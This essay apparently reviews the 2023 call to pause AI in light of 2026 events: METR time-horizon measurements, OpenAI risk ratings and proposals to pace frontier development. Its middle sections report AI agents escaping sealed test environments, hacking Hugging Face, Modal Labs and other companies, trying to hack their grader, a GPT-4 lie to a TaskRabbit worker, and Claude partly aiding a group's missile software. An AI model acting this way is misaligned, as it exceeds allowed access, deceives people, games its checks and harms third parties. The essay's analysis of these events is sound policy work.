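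The lead has changed hands 17 times since Opus took it, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, a six-month pause in 2026 would span three or four changes of leader, and several companies would have to stop at once. Each new leader has improved on the last by less than GPT-4 improved on its predecessor. Beth Barnes had wanted labs to take small steps with a safety check at each one. Competition has produced small steps but leaves only a few weeks for each check.

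### From minutes to hours

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 about what would follow if GPT-5 was as big a step above GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been above GPT-3. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Epoch AI compared the two steps and found dramatic improvements both times. But it had to use different tests for each step, choosing the ones people cared about in each period, so the comparison can't show that the steps were equal. Epoch conceded that no single objective measure exists.

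METR, the organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, has tried to put models from different years on one scale. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can do, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the AI model tools, runs it six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates a task's length to the model's chance of success. Such a curve has the form

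p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, k is how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose h is 3.5 minutes and k is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance on a task that takes a person 53 seconds, a 20 per cent chance on a 14-minute task, and a chance of about 5 per cent on a task of one hour.

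In a table published in January 2026, METR put GPT-4's 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes. On 8 May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is more than 270 times as long, or about eight doublings in a little over three years.

A person needs far longer than 3.5 minutes to set up a phishing campaign or install a language model on a new server, so the 3.5-minute figure fits ARC's finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at surviving on its own. The comparison is loose because ARC never published success rates for its tasks.

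METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview's true horizon could be well beyond that. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, after it had published the GPT-4 figure, but no plausible correction would close a 270-fold gap.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster. A horizon of that length does not mean that the model can do half of everything that takes a person 16 hours. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

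METR's professionals start without any background on the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone already doing the job would probably need less time. The tasks are also tidier than real work, because a computer must be able to mark the answers. When METR judged the work as a whole, the agents did substantially worse. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. The growth in horizons is much better established than their length, and FLI's argument about future models depended on the growth.

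### When the danger signs appeared

OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. The dates of these ratings are the clearest for comparing the fears of 2023 with what happened.

| Event | Date | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI first treats a model as High in biology | July 2025 | 2 years 4 months |
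| OpenAI first treats a model as High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | 2 years 10 months |
| OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 3 years 4 months |
| OpenAI first rates a model Critical in cybersecurity | September 2026 | 3 years 5 months |

OpenAI gave both High ratings as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the danger, though it had not shown that the danger was real. Even so, this was a large change from GPT-4, which OpenAI's testers had found to be of limited use for weapons or hacking.

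On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and Modal Labs. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and trying to raise their score. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

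In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the agents as a swarm that sacrificed its own members for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading it. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company, but it is based on an event that had just happened.

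GPT-4 needed the researchers' help at several stages of the TaskRabbit test. Three years later, OpenAI's agents carried out a complex plan that nobody had given them. Stuart Russell had been unwilling to rule out that GPT-4's successors could do this.

The agents did this while OpenAI was still testing the models involved, before releasing them. This supports FLI's decision to target training instead of release, since a rule about sales would not have applied. It also supports Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that testing a finished model can come too late. He had also predicted that trouble with a system like GPT-5 would come from the software people attached to it, and the agents did need tools to act on the internet.

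Anthropic was also affected. During a cybersecurity test, its Claude model broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed and entered the systems of three real companies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. The UK's AI Security Institute has documented further unauthorised actions online by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio thought misuse by people was the more likely danger, and that has happened too. Digital Trends cites a Washington Post report that an armed group in northern Yemen used Claude to help write software for steering rockets and missiles. Claude refused many of the group's requests but not all. After a guided rocket failed in a test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. The group did not succeed in building the weapons.

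### AGI by 2026

The forecast of AGI by 2026 that Max Tegmark cited has held up less well than the fears about autonomy. He also told Albergotti in September 2023 that forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence within a year of AGI. In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 on a stricter question about the first general AI system.

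The weaker question requires one system that can pass as human in conversation, do well on reading and mathematics tests, and learn an old video game. The stricter one also requires it to assemble a model car, so part of the four-year gap comes from the added robotics requirement. Tegmark's 2026 date probably came from the weaker question. If so, the forecast date has moved about two years later in just under three years, and the event is now forecast to be about two years away instead of three.

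People inside the labs also still thought it was close, like Tegmark's contacts in 2023, who spoke of two years or less. In July 2026, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, was plausible within two years. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, thought the leading labs were "very close" to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

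Models have improved enormously since 2023, so the insiders of that year were right about the direction of progress. They were wrong about when AGI would arrive, and a sceptic can fairly say that people have spent three years predicting it was two years away. FLI's argument depended only on the direction, because it didn't assume AGI would arrive in any particular year.

### Too early, or time to prepare?

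If the line was meant to mark the point where models became dangerous, it was drawn too early. The first High rating came in July 2025, and the first real damage came in July 2026.

Amodei takes this view. In January 2026 he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), and he thought alarm about AI in 2023 and 2024 had often been exaggerated. In September he wrote that a pause had "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, and he thought they were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying them to learn how to control later models with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

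ARC's tests support most of this description, but GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker was at least a small deception, so the comparison with bacteria goes too far. The comparison also conflicts with Piper's opinion at the time that models had just become good enough for useful safety experiments. Amodei has an interest here too, because his company built the model that finally passed GPT-4, and a longer pause, or one defined by ability, might have delayed it.

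A better argument for waiting doesn't depend on how weak GPT-4 was. Mowshowitz quotes an AI commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless, and who still thinks a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He changed his mind about slowing down now because AI agents have made the best safety researchers he knows much faster. On this view, a six-month pause in 2026 would allow far more safety research than one in 2023 would have.

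The argument for the earlier date is that shared safety protocols and government oversight take a long time to prepare. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". If the three years and four months after GPT-4's release were not enough to build those tools, anyone who wanted them by the summer of 2026 needed to start before it.

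This shows that preparation should have started early, but not that labs had to stop training while it went on. Governments could have worked on oversight with or without a pause, and the signatories of 2026 ask for the tools but not for a pause. It is also unclear whether labs would have spent six months of 2023 on work they neglected for the next three years.

The delay itself would have been of little use. A full six-month delay would have moved the attack on Hugging Face to around January 2027, and the real delay would probably have been shorter, because Mowshowitz had expected the labs to make up most of the time. The pause would have been useful only if the labs had kept the habit of stopping together, as he and Jess Riedel hoped.

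Mowshowitz supported the 2023 letter on balance, when models were much weaker. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that until the break-in he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down in 2026, because it was premature and the tools for doing it were poor. These positions are consistent if he valued the 2023 pause as practice and thought a forced slowdown without that practice would go badly. After the break-in, he thought that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems, and that the industry was at or near a critical point.

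### Where later appeals drew the line

None of the main appeals since 2023 has named a model as its limit. FLI's own *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would significantly outperform all people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

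FLI had moved the line from GPT-4, a product on sale, to superintelligence, which nobody had built. This also answered, at least in principle, Scott Aaronson's question about when to resume, because the ban has conditions for ending and the pause had none. But a lab cannot tell before training whether a particular run will produce superintelligence. Yudkowsky's warning that a lab might cross a critical line without noticing applies more to this limit than to GPT-4, which anyone could at least use and compare with a new model.

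The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", without drawing a line like "more powerful than GPT-4". They were concerned about AI being used to build AI, which can speed up even if no single model is remarkable. Mowshowitz thought the statement was skilfully written, because people could sign it without agreeing that the time to slow down had come or that AI might kill everyone.

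The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, whose scaling curves had helped persuade labs to build ever-larger models. Mowshowitz quotes one count that found 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, thought the wording far too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models escaping from tests or the end of humanity.

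OpenAI endorsed the statement and wrote that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI, close to the wording FLI had challenged in 2023. Altman went further that week, telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. According to Axios, he also said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

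Amodei was more definite about timing in his September essay. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" because of the break-in and the speed at which AI had been helping to build its successors since the summer, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, then common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an agreement that included authoritarian governments. Altman replied that he agreed, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, which also noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public.

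Amodei filled in some of the details on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law for the leading companies instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports two limits in it:

- Regulators could block a company from training or releasing a model above certain ability thresholds unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei preferred this to a cap on compute.
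- For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to develop the next one, except for safety work.

The ability thresholds are close to what FLI seems to have meant by "more powerful", with an expert agency deciding what counts. Amodei gave no values for them, so his proposal has the same gap Altman complained about in FLI's letter. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly defines pacing as delaying AI above a specified level of ability, so someone still has to specify the level. The waiting period is much easier to check because it is measured in days.

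Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Diario TI reports that no incident prompted the decision. Although Amodei rejects pauses, this is a pause before a large training run, which is where FLI wanted labs to stop. It is about a quarter as long as the pause FLI proposed and applies to only one company.

Critics consider it far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, much as Tegmark had in 2023, and took Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. Then he read that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that AI,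 once it was improving itself, might need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he feared, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks.
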